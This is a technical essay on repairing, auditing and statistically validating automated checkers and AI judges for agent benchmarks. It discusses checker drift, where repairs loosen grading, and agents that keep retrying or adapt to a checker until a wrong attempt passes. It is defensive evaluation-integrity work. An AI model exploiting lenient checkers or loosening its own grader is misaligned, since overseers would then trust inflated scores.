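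The researchers fixed the last rule in advance. It used a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the one observed. The test swaps the old and new versions' results on a random selection of tasks, recalculates the gain, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of recalculated gains that are at least as large as the real one. The test swaps whole tasks because one checker's verdicts on several cases tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. An edit with a p-value below 0.05 got a second run. The researchers would have adopted it only if the second run also showed a gain and the p-value for both runs together was below 0.05.

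Such a test is hard to pass with few tasks. Suppose an edit improves the checkers for four of 19 validation tasks, about a fifth of the set, and changes nothing else. There are 16 ways to swap or not swap those four, and the real result is the best of them, so the p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. The edit fails the test even though it made no checker worse.

### What a strict rule costs

Both general edits passed under the loosest rule and none passed under the strictest, but this doesn't quite show that strict rules stop progress. The strict phase lasted only seven rounds, came after the easier improvements had been made, and tested different kinds of edits from different proposers.

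The loosest rule could also have accepted a useless edit. If results on four benchmarks moved up or down at random, such an edit would have about a 1 in 16 chance of making none of them worse. With 11 useless edits, the chance that at least one passed would be about half. Zhang and colleagues also found that two runs of the same setup on τ²-bench differed in kappa by 0.04 in one case and 0.08 in another, so a small gain in a single run is weak evidence that an edit helped. Removing all nine of Veritas's authoring principles lowered kappa on τ²-bench from 0.79 to 0.25, which is strong evidence for the principles as a group but not for the two that the loop added.

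Still, a strict rule rejects some useful edits. Suppose an edit truly raises agreement by one standard error, the typical size of the random variation in the measured gain. It will show some gain about 84% of the time, but its first run will give a p-value below 0.05 only about 26% of the time. An edit with no effect will meet that threshold 5% of the time. The best remedy is to test on more tasks, which reduces the random variation without changing the real gain.

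One rejected idea later proved valuable. In the strict phase, the researchers had Veritas declare which evidence each check used and which requirements no evidence could settle. These declarations were informative, but the edit that enforced them didn't pass the acceptance rule. After the loop ended, the researchers dropped the enforcement and gave Veritas a list of the available evidence at the start. Removing this list lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.73 on τ²-bench and from 0.74 to 0.58 on SWE-bench Verified. Rejecting the first version may have been right, but rejected edits are worth storing with their results, because a loop that deletes them would have lost this idea.

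Another rejected idea was to test each new checker on made-up wrong work. This may have failed because Veritas's checkers mostly err by rejecting correct work, which tests on wrong work can't reveal.

The official verdicts are also an imperfect standard. If an official checker is too lenient, a generated checker that correctly rejects faulty work counts as wrong, and the loop will favor edits that loosen the checks. The published results also can't fully rule out overfitting. The τ²-bench and SWE-bench figures come from the fit and validation tasks that the researchers used to design Veritas. Better evidence comes from two benchmarks that they added after settling the main parts of the design. Veritas scored a kappa of 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on TB-Science, compared with 0.39 and 0.47 for the best general-purpose coding tool on each.

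A repair to one checker usually needs no significance test, because the checker should return the same verdict every time on the same frozen state. The developer can therefore require the right verdict on every known-answer case. VeriEvolve also requires a revision to keep all earlier verdicts on test states, and this rule works for the same reason. Statistical tests matter when the developer changes something that varies between runs, such as the judge's prompt or the repairer's instructions.

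### Raising agreement without adding false acceptances

An edit can raise kappa and still add false acceptances. Rosset and colleagues did not allow such edits when they had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, tune their judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. The agent edited the judge, tested it on 140 runs that people had labeled and compared its verdicts with their labels. Each edit had to raise kappa, and the system automatically undid any edit that raised the rate of false acceptances. A second AI agent checked whether the first had copied examples from the labeled runs into the prompts.

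In one experiment, the agent started with the judge's code and general design principles but blank prompts. Its kappa leveled off at about 0.55. A human expert had reached about 0.7 in 32 experiments over three weeks, while the agent ran as many in about a day. Rosset and colleagues noticed that the agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording, whereas the expert had found broader rules, such as separating minor quibbles from serious failures. The acceptance rule may have encouraged small changes, because a large one is more likely to introduce at least one new false acceptance before all its parts are in place.

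In the other experiment, the agent started from the expert's version and improved on it. Its edit log shows how random variation can distort decisions to accept or reject edits. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. The system kept the sixth edit, which scored well, and undid the next two, which seemed to lower kappa. The agent then reran the judge without changing anything and got a kappa of only 0.64, which showed that the sixth edit's score had been partly luck. It retried the eighth edit, which this time passed.

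A loop that compares each new version with the best score so far will tend to keep versions that scored well by chance and reject better ones that come later. The developer should therefore rerun the current version alongside each proposed one, preferably several times.

The limit on false acceptances also depended on very few runs. The judge gives separate grades for how well the agent worked and whether it succeeded, and three edits failed because of false acceptances on the first grade. Their rates of 5.9% and 8.8% match two and three mistakes among 34 runs. A single extra mistake could apparently make an edit fail, however many false rejections it corrected. This rule is defensible for a grader that will be used in training, but it needs a larger set of wrong runs. The agent also tuned and scored the judge on the same 140 runs, so the judge may do worse on new runs.

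### How long a checker should stay fixed

If the checker changes while a developer is comparing agents, a difference in scores may come from the checker. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that improves agents and their judges together. The judges are AI reviewers of code, papers and mathematical proofs. The system divides its search into periods called epochs, and during each epoch one frozen judge grades all the agents that need a judge.

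Meanwhile, the system develops challengers to the frozen judge and tests them on held-out labels, such as human grades for Olympiad proofs. At the end of an epoch, a challenger takes over only if it scores higher than the current judge on these labels. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F),$$

where $S$ is the number of correct verdicts and $F$ the number of wrong ones. A challenger that gets nine of ten cases right scores about 0.64 and loses to a judge that got 80 of 100 right, which scores about 0.73. A tie leaves the current judge in place.

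A worse judge can still win by chance. If every measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of the true one, the winner can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than its predecessor. With errors of up to three percentage points, a promotion could therefore lower true accuracy by up to six points. Repeated selection on the same labels also favors judges that happen to suit those labels, so Iacob and colleagues keep a separate test set that the system never uses during the search.

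When a new judge replaces an old one, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, then regrades stored work as the search returns to it. In a comparison run that kept the old scores, a new judge barely changed the ranking of the agents. A developer who regrades frozen runs with a new checker should record which version produced each score.

Regrading after every change would take a lot of computation, so each epoch lasts longer than the one before. If the cumulative number of evaluations grows by a factor of $g$ from one checkpoint to the next, regrading everything at each checkpoint takes at most $g/(g-1)$ times as many regradings as there are evaluations. With $g = 2$ and 1,000 evaluations, that is at most 2,000 regradings.

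The system can also collect work that the replaced judge accepted and reward later judges for rejecting it. For scientific papers, this produced a judge that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. The method would be risky for a checker, because most of the work a decent checker accepts is correct. Only runs that someone has confirmed were wrongly accepted belong in the collection.

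The held-out labels are especially important here because the agents and judges share code. In the search on DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts that both the programmer and its reviewer used, so one bad edit could affect both. The best programmer from this search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search whose evaluation never changed. This result is encouraging for improving judges and agents together, but it doesn't show how much freezing contributed.

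### Accepting updates without labels

Many developers have no held-out labels. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves an agent and its judge during a single task without outside feedback. The judge collects evidence by opening files and querying the application instead of relying on the agent's account. The method changes only the instructions, skills and checks that the agent and judge use, while the task's requirements, the acceptance rules and the models stay fixed.

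When an update to the judge is proposed, the old and new versions inspect the same work. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares their reports twice, reversing the order the second time because language models can favor whichever report comes first. The new version replaces the old one only if it wins both comparisons.

Before the method adopts an update to the agent, the updated agent must also attempt the task, and its new output must win two comparisons, each in both orders. If the judge prefers an earlier output, the method returns that output but doesn't adopt the update. On one sales task, the method chose a correct new output but withheld the update because the final comparison didn't clearly favor it.

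Lin and colleagues later used benchmark scores to check these decisions on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflow tasks. Their rule rejected 89.3% of the agent updates that made results worse, while a version of the Red Queen method that they adapted to work without labels rejected 71.2%. But about 22% of the updates their rule accepted, excluding ties, made results worse.

The evidence for the judge updates is more direct. When the original and updated judges chose from the same six outputs per task, the original judge's choices passed 31.2% of the time and the updated judge's passed 35.8%. Outside feedback was still valuable. A reference method that used benchmark scores during its search passed 42.6% of the tasks, compared with 37.0% for the full method.

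This comparison doesn't show that Lin and colleagues' rule is better than promotion against held-out labels, because the adapted version of Red Queen lacked the labels that its original rule depends on. The same model also served as agent, judge, editor and reviewer, which weakens the separation of roles. On a finance task, the judge mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. Comparing two reports in both orders won't expose a misreading that occurs in both orders. The experiments lasted only three rounds per task, so they provide little evidence about a checker repaired over months.

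For a checker that will grade many runs, agreement among models is probably enough reason to withhold a repair but not to approve one. A developer who can get only a few dozen human labels should reserve some of them for approving repairs.

### When to stop

The usual stopping rule is to repair until the judge accepts the result or the budget runs out. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, show how this can do damage. They study loops in which one model judges a plan, such as a solution to a math problem, and another revises it. Their stopping method, VRR-Stop, uses four probabilities:

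| Symbol | Probability |
|---|---|
| $f_a$ | The judge accepts a wrong plan |
| $f_r$ | The judge rejects a correct plan |
| $\alpha$ | A repair fixes a wrong plan |
| $\beta$ | A repair breaks a correct plan |

If a share $q$ of the plans is correct and the loop repairs all of them once more, the new share is

$$q' = q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha.$$

The judge accepts a share $q(1-f_r) + (1-q)f_a$ of plans, where $q$ is the share of plans that are correct, $f_r$ is the share of correct plans it rejects, and $f_a$ is the share of wrong plans it accepts. If $f_r$ and $f_a$ stay constant and the judge accepts correct plans more often than wrong ones, acceptance rises and falls with $q$. But if these error rates change, for instance because the repairer produces mistakes that the judge is more likely to miss, acceptance can rise while $q$ falls. Suppose $q$ falls from 70% to 60%, $f_r$ stays at 10%,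 and $f_a$ rises from 20% to 50%. Acceptance then rises from 69% to 74%.

VRR-Stop doesn't treat acceptance as the measure of success. It asks the judge for several verdicts on the current plan and combines them with the judge's estimated error rates to get the probability $b$ that the plan is correct. Another repair then changes the chance of a correct plan by

$$G = (1-b)\alpha - b\beta,$$

and the loop stops when $G$ is zero or negative, which happens once $b$ reaches $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Across three repairers that Wu and colleagues measured, this threshold ranged from 0.29 to 0.95. No fixed number of rounds or level of confidence would have suited all three.

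In the main experiment, a small 2024-era model solved 500 school math problems, and the researchers deliberately disrupted the repairs with a mismatched prompt. Without repair, 70.0% of the answers were correct. Five rounds of repair lowered this to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop raised it to 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. The gain over no repair could be due to chance, so the main benefit of VRR-Stop was that it avoided the losses from repeated repair. When the repairer worked well, five rounds gave 87.5% correct answers, compared with 84.5% for VRR-Stop.

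The method also needs a judge that can tell correct plans from wrong ones. With one judge that barely could, VRR-Stop ended at 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without repair. For such cases, Wu and colleagues offer a simpler rule that keeps the best plan so far unless a new one gets at least five more of the judge's eight votes. This rule ended at 79.3%.

The formula for $G$ also applies to checkers if $b$ is the share of the checker's verdicts that are correct, $\alpha$ is the share of wrong verdicts that a repair corrects, and $\beta$ is the share of right verdicts that it breaks. Wei and colleagues' checkers agreed with people on 85.2% of tasks before the repairs and 94.1% afterwards. If we treat this agreement as accuracy, a round that corrected half of the wrong verdicts would help the original checkers as long as it broke less than about 8.7% of the right ones. This limit falls as a checker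 gets more accurate, and for the repaired checkers it would be about 3.1%.

The experimental results apply less well to checkers. One change can spoil a whole plan, while a bad edit to a checker often affects only some criteria. A developer can also rerun a checker on known-answer cases and return to the previous version if it gets any wrong, which keeps $\beta$ low on the kinds of work those cases cover. But VRR-Stop estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from up to 300 labeled pairs of plans before and after repair, and few repair loops will have that many. The repair rates reported by Wei and colleagues measure agreement with the judge, so they can't replace these labels.

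For most checkers, a simpler rule is enough. The developer keeps the current version unless a repair corrects at least one confirmed error and breaks no known-answer case. If a fixed number of attempts fail, the loop stops and the disputed criterion goes to a person.

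## Auditing the whole loop

Someone outside the loop usually receives only a repaired checker, a table of scores and perhaps an agreement rate. These can look the same whether the repairs corrected the checker or merely loosened it. To tell which happened, that person needs the loop's records, the stored runs and a few hundred human labels.

### The records to ask for

| Record | What an outsider can do with it |
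|---|---|
| Every version of the checker, with its date and the version it replaced | Regrade old runs and find the repair that changed a verdict |
| The disagreement behind each repair, with both verdicts and the judge's reasons | See whether a repair copied a mistake by the judge |
| The attribution and the evidence for it | Compare a sample of attributions with the stored states |
| The person or model that approved the repair | Find repairs that one model diagnosed, wrote and approved |
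| Every verdict that the repair changed, on all stored runs | Look for changes that the stated reason doesn't explain |
| Rejected repairs and every use of held-out labels | Judge how far repeated selection may have flattered the result |

The lessons that Wei and colleagues' loop records explain each repair but don't show which other verdicts it changed.

The records are also of little use if someone has since edited the files behind them. Zhang and colleagues store a content hash of every input that Veritas uses to build a checker. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Hashes of the stored runs let an outsider confirm that those runs are the ones the loop graded.

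A version history lets an auditor measure how a checker performed after each round of repairs. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which describes a program that compares answers with reference answers, reports such results for every accepted round. The program's rules covered 1,840 of the 5,000 examples in a monitoring set after five rounds and 2,109 after ten. If a repair loop's gains shrink like this, the late repairs deserve the closest look, because each has less left to fix but can still break something. Coverage doesn't measure accuracy, so an auditor who replays old versions should also count correct verdicts.

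### Who controls the audit

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train together with a bank of skills, which are written instructions the agents read while they work. It tests how well the agents cope when the skills are reworded, incomplete or wrong. A standard set of tools makes these changes, rather than the agents' developers, because "an evaluation whose conditions the evaluated party controls is not an evaluation".

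The same principle makes sense for repair loops. An agent's developer shouldn't choose which runs lead to repairs, which runs people label or which version of the checker produces the published score. If one company both builds the agent and runs the loop, it can publish hashes of its final checker and stored runs before an outsider draws the random sample, so that it can't change either afterwards without being noticed. Feng and colleagues also release the rewritten skills, since the same prompt may not produce the same text twice. For the same reason, an auditor needs the repaired checkers as well as the prompts that produced them.

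With the worst of the tested rewrites, the agents' success rates fell 5 to 13 points below their published peaks, erasing 52–93% of what the skills had added. Feng and colleagues blame a rule that keeps a change to the skills only when it helps the current agent. A loop that keeps a checker repair only when the agent's score rises would have a similar bias, though they didn't study checkers.

### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

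| Test | Result that should cause alarm |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the current checker three times on the same stored states | A verdict changes between runs or differs from the published one |
| 2. Regrade all stored runs with the old and new checkers, and count the changes in each direction | Nearly all changes turn fails into passes, or the records don't explain some of them |
| 3. Compare score changes for agents whose runs led to repairs with those for other agents | The agents whose runs led to repairs gain clearly more |
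| 4. Have people label a random sample without seeing either verdict | The reported success rate lies outside the interval that the labels give |

A program that only reads stored files should pass the first test easily, but a checker that calls a language model may not. The benchmark MCP-Atlas uses one AI judge for all its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the same answers twice, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

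The second test needs two counts because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. Feng and colleagues point out that if three tasks turn from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the success rate stays the same although six outcomes have changed. If $n_+$ verdicts change from fail to pass and $n_-$ from pass to fail among $N$ runs, the score changes by $(n_+ - n_-)/N$, but the share of changed verdicts is $(n_+ + n_-)/N$.

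In the earlier example of checker drift, attribution screened out three quarters of the judge's mistakes. The repairs turned 75 fails into passes and no passes into fails. This one-sided change is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove drift, since repairing a checker that was too strict would also produce it. Labeling the 75 runs settles the question, showing that 57 of the new verdicts are correct and 18 are wrong. Because the old and new checkers agree on every other run, these labels are enough to show that accuracy rose by $(57-18)/1000$, or 3.9 points. The changed verdicts are therefore the best ones for humans to label first.

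An auditor should also check whether each changed verdict fits the recorded reason for the repair. The darktable repair corrected where the checker looks up tag names, so it should have changed only verdicts about tags. If a verdict about star ratings changed too, the record is incomplete or the repair had an unintended effect.

For the third test, the drift example included an equally good agent whose runs led to no repairs. It finished 1.8 points behind the first agent, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors that could easily be chance. If every disagreement had loosened the checker, the gap would have been 7.2 points, or more than five standard errors. So the test detects heavy drift but can miss mild drift. The comparison agents should come from other developers, because a closely related agent may make the same mistakes and benefit from the same bad repairs.

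A clear difference can also have a harmless cause, such as a valid route that only the first agent takes. Labeling that agent's changed verdicts shows whether the cause is harmless.

Readers can't run this test on Wei and colleagues' published results. The run that exposed the darktable bug came from Kimi K2.6, which has a success rate of 58.8% in their table of agents. The table gives one success rate per agent, so it doesn't show whether the repairs helped Kimi K2.6 more than the others.

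All of these results are worth breaking down by application, because a repaired checker might improve on 32 applications and start accepting anything on the 33rd. Xu and colleagues choose between grading programs by comparing each program's accuracy on the kind of flaw it detects worst, since a good average can hide poor accuracy on one kind of flaw.

### Labeling a random sample

The first three tests can't find errors that both versions of the checker make. To find those errors, people have to label a random sample of runs, including runs on which the checker and the judge agree. The labelers shouldn't see either verdict, because a judge's reasoning can sway them.

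Sampling each group of runs separately gives more information from the same number of labels. Suppose a checker and a judge grade 1,000 runs. Both pass 550, both fail 300, and they disagree on 150. People label all 150 disputed runs and a random sample from each of the other two groups.

| Group | Runs | Labeled | Correct among those labeled | Estimated correct in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
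| Both pass | 550 | 100 | 96 | 528 |
| Both fail | 300 | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| Disagree | 150 | 150 | 70 | 70 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **310** | | **613** |

The estimated success rate is 61.3%. In general, if group $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of the runs and people find a share $\hat p_h$ of its $n_h$ labeled runs correct, then

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}},$$

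where the sum for the standard error leaves out any group that people labeled completely. Here it is

$$\sqrt{0.55^2 \times \frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100} + 0.30^2 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{60}} \approx 0.0137.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points, or 58.6% to 64.0%. If the checker had passed 100 of the 150 disputed runs, it would report 65.0%, which is outside the interval. With 310 labels spread randomly over all the runs, the interval would be about ±5.4 points.

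The ±2.7-point margin is slightly wider than necessary because the samples cover a sizable share of each group. Correcting for that narrows it to ±2.4 points. Both margins apply only to these 1,000 runs. If 61.3% is used to estimate how the agent would do on new runs of the same kind, the margin is about ±3.9 points.

The sample also gives an estimate of about 37 shared errors, which never appeared as disagreements. About 22 are wrong runs that both graders passed, and about 15 are correct runs that both failed. This estimate is rough because it depends on only seven labeled errors. Four wrong runs in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, or about 6 to 55 wrong runs among the 550 that both graders passed.

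Labelers make mistakes too, so the batch should include a few runs whose correct verdict the auditor already knows. Zhang and colleagues tested their AI auditor in a similar way, giving it one checker they had written to be correct and one with a planted bug. It reported nothing on the first and found the bug in the second.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose all 100 labeled runs in the first group had been correct. The formula above would give that group a standard error of zero, as if the other 450 runs were certain to be correct too. That is clearly too optimistic. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a large group is wrong, the chance that $n$ random runs are all correct is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This falls to 5% when

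$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the source of the 95% limit of about $3/n$ given earlier for clean random samples. With 100 clean labels, the error rate could still be 3%, or about 16 wrong runs among the 550. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean labels.

Even a checker with a low error rate may not be enough if an agent can keep trying until it passes. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a checker that is reliable on single attempts can accumulate false acceptances when a system adapts to the checker's earlier verdicts. A checker that accepts 3% of wrong attempts would accept at least one of 15 independent wrong attempts 37% of the time. An agent that learns from each rejection could get a wrong attempt accepted more often. An auditor should therefore ask how many attempts each published pass took.

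### Correcting scores without labeling every run

New runs arrive faster than people can label them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small labeled sample to correct a judge's scores on a much larger unlabeled sample. The paper is about AI judges, but the algebra holds for any grader that returns pass or fail.

Let $q_1$ be the share of correct runs that the grader passes and $q_0$ the share of wrong runs that it fails. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the grader passes a share $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of all runs. Solving for $\theta$ gives the estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

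$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the drift example, the checker with screened repairs passes 597 of 600 correct runs and fails 342 of 400 wrong ones, so $q_1 = 0.995$ and $q_0 = 0.855$. Its measured success rate is 65.5%. The formula gives $(0.655 + 0.855 - 1)/0.85 = 0.60$, which is the true rate.

In practice, $q_0$ and $q_1$ come from labels and are uncertain. If people had labeled $m_1$ correct runs and $m_0$ wrong ones, and the grader had graded $n$ others, the approximate standard error would be

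$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}.$$

For 1,000 graded runs and 100 labels of each kind, the interval is about ±4.8 points. Estimating the success rate from the 200 labels alone would give about ±6.8 points. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, so that a sample with no grading errors doesn't lead to an estimate that the grader is perfect.

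The correction doesn't always beat averaging the human labels. By their analysis, a grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong work must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can do so. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition for that benchmark. Wei and colleagues' repaired checkers agreed with people on 94% of tasks and their judge did on 79%, so the correction would probably be worthwhile for the checkers but not the judge.

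### When one correction doesn't fit every agent

The formula allows the success rate to change from one set of runs to the next, but $q_0$ and $q_1$ must stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when they differ between models, applying the same correction to both can make the more accurate model look worse. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After the shared correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with another. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

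This happened because both judges graded Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's. Fiedler measures reliability with $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the score Yin and colleagues use for checkers, except that a perfect score is 1. One judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The estimator divides by $J$, so a smaller $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the models.

Checker drift creates this kind of mismatch. In the example, $q_0$ is 0.855 for the agent whose runs led to repairs and 0.90 for the other. If an auditor applies the first agent's correction to both, the agents' scores of 65.5% and 63.7% become 60.0% and 57.9%. This widens the gap between two equally good agents from 1.8 to 2.1 points.

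Labeling some runs from every agent is therefore safer. Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0$, $q_1$ and $J$ with intervals, along with the difference in $J$ between the models being compared. A clearly nonzero difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On math questions, where the two models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero, the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

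An auditor who has labels for each agent can also use an estimator called PPI++. It takes the success rate among the agent's labeled runs and adjusts it according to how the grader's pass rate differs between labeled and unlabeled runs. The adjustment shrinks if the grader is poor. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 13 to 15 points. No formula fully corrected for judges this weak, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases.

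### Why a held-out set wears out

Held-out labels give an unbiased result only if nobody has used them to make choices about the checker. Each time a developer keeps a repair because it did well on the held-out runs, the checker becomes a little more fitted to those runs.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 attributes each and assigned each point one of two labels at random, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the points for training and held out the other half. They kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, then built a simple classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. Each check of an attribute against the held-out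 set had revealed a little about that set, and thousands of these checks together produced the false result.

A repair loop uses its held-out labels far less often but usually has far fewer of them. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) gives a similar warning about internal benchmarks that companies repeatedly use to choose between versions of a system. Xu and colleagues' method uses the same held-out comparisons at each scheduled update of the grading program, so success at a late update is weaker evidence than success at the first.

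Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout puts a small program between the developer and the held-out set. When the developer asks to check a result, the program compares the result's value on the training set with its value on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns only the training value. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false result.

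The number of overfitted results that Thresholdout can handle grows roughly with the square of the size of the held-out set. But the formal guarantee requires more held-out cases than most repair loops have. With the theorem's constants, keeping 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence would take over five million cases, even with a budget of one overfitted result. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say that the theoretical values aren't meant for direct use.

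A simpler idea from the same paper, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes, is to return only yes or no. Ten yes-or-no answers have at most 1,024 possible sequences, so the chance that the next result is misleading is at most 1,024 times what it would be with fresh labels. If the developer stops after the first yes, only 11 sequences are possible. This limit is very cautious, but it shows why a held-out set stays useful for longer when the answers reveal little about it.

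For a checker, I would turn this into the following routine:

1. Use known-answer cases and a separate validation set for everyday repairs.
2. Consult the held-out labels only when a new version is about to replace the current one.
3. Return only "accept" or "reject", never the score or the runs that the checker got wrong.
4. Set the number of consultations in advance and log each one.
5. When that number runs out, move the old runs into the validation set and label a fresh random sample of recent ones.

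The developer should measure the published accuracy on another set and use that set only once. Zhang and colleagues' published results leave out their held-out test tasks, so an outsider could still use those tasks for one clean test of Veritas.

### Publishing scores after a repair

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the checker produced it. Suppose a developer reports 58.0% for an agent in spring, repairs the checker over the summer, and reports 68.0% for a new agent in autumn. The increase could come from the new agent, the repaired checker, or both. Regrading the spring runs with the repaired checker separates the two effects.

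| | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| Spring agent | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Autumn agent | not graded | 68.0% |

The repairs account for 7.5 of the 10 points and the new agent for 2.5. The developer should publish the 7.5 as a separate figure, along with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. If the spring runs no longer exist, the developer can grade the autumn runs with the old checker, if someone kept a copy. If the old checker is gone too, the two scores aren't comparable, and the table should mark them as coming from different versions of the checker.

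The developer should report every agent's regraded score, name the agents whose runs led to repairs, and give the success rate estimated from human labels, with its interval and the number of labels used.

Wei and colleagues also repair checkers for finished tasks, so two teams could report results on the same 1,000 tasks but have used different checkers. The task list doesn't identify which checkers a team used.
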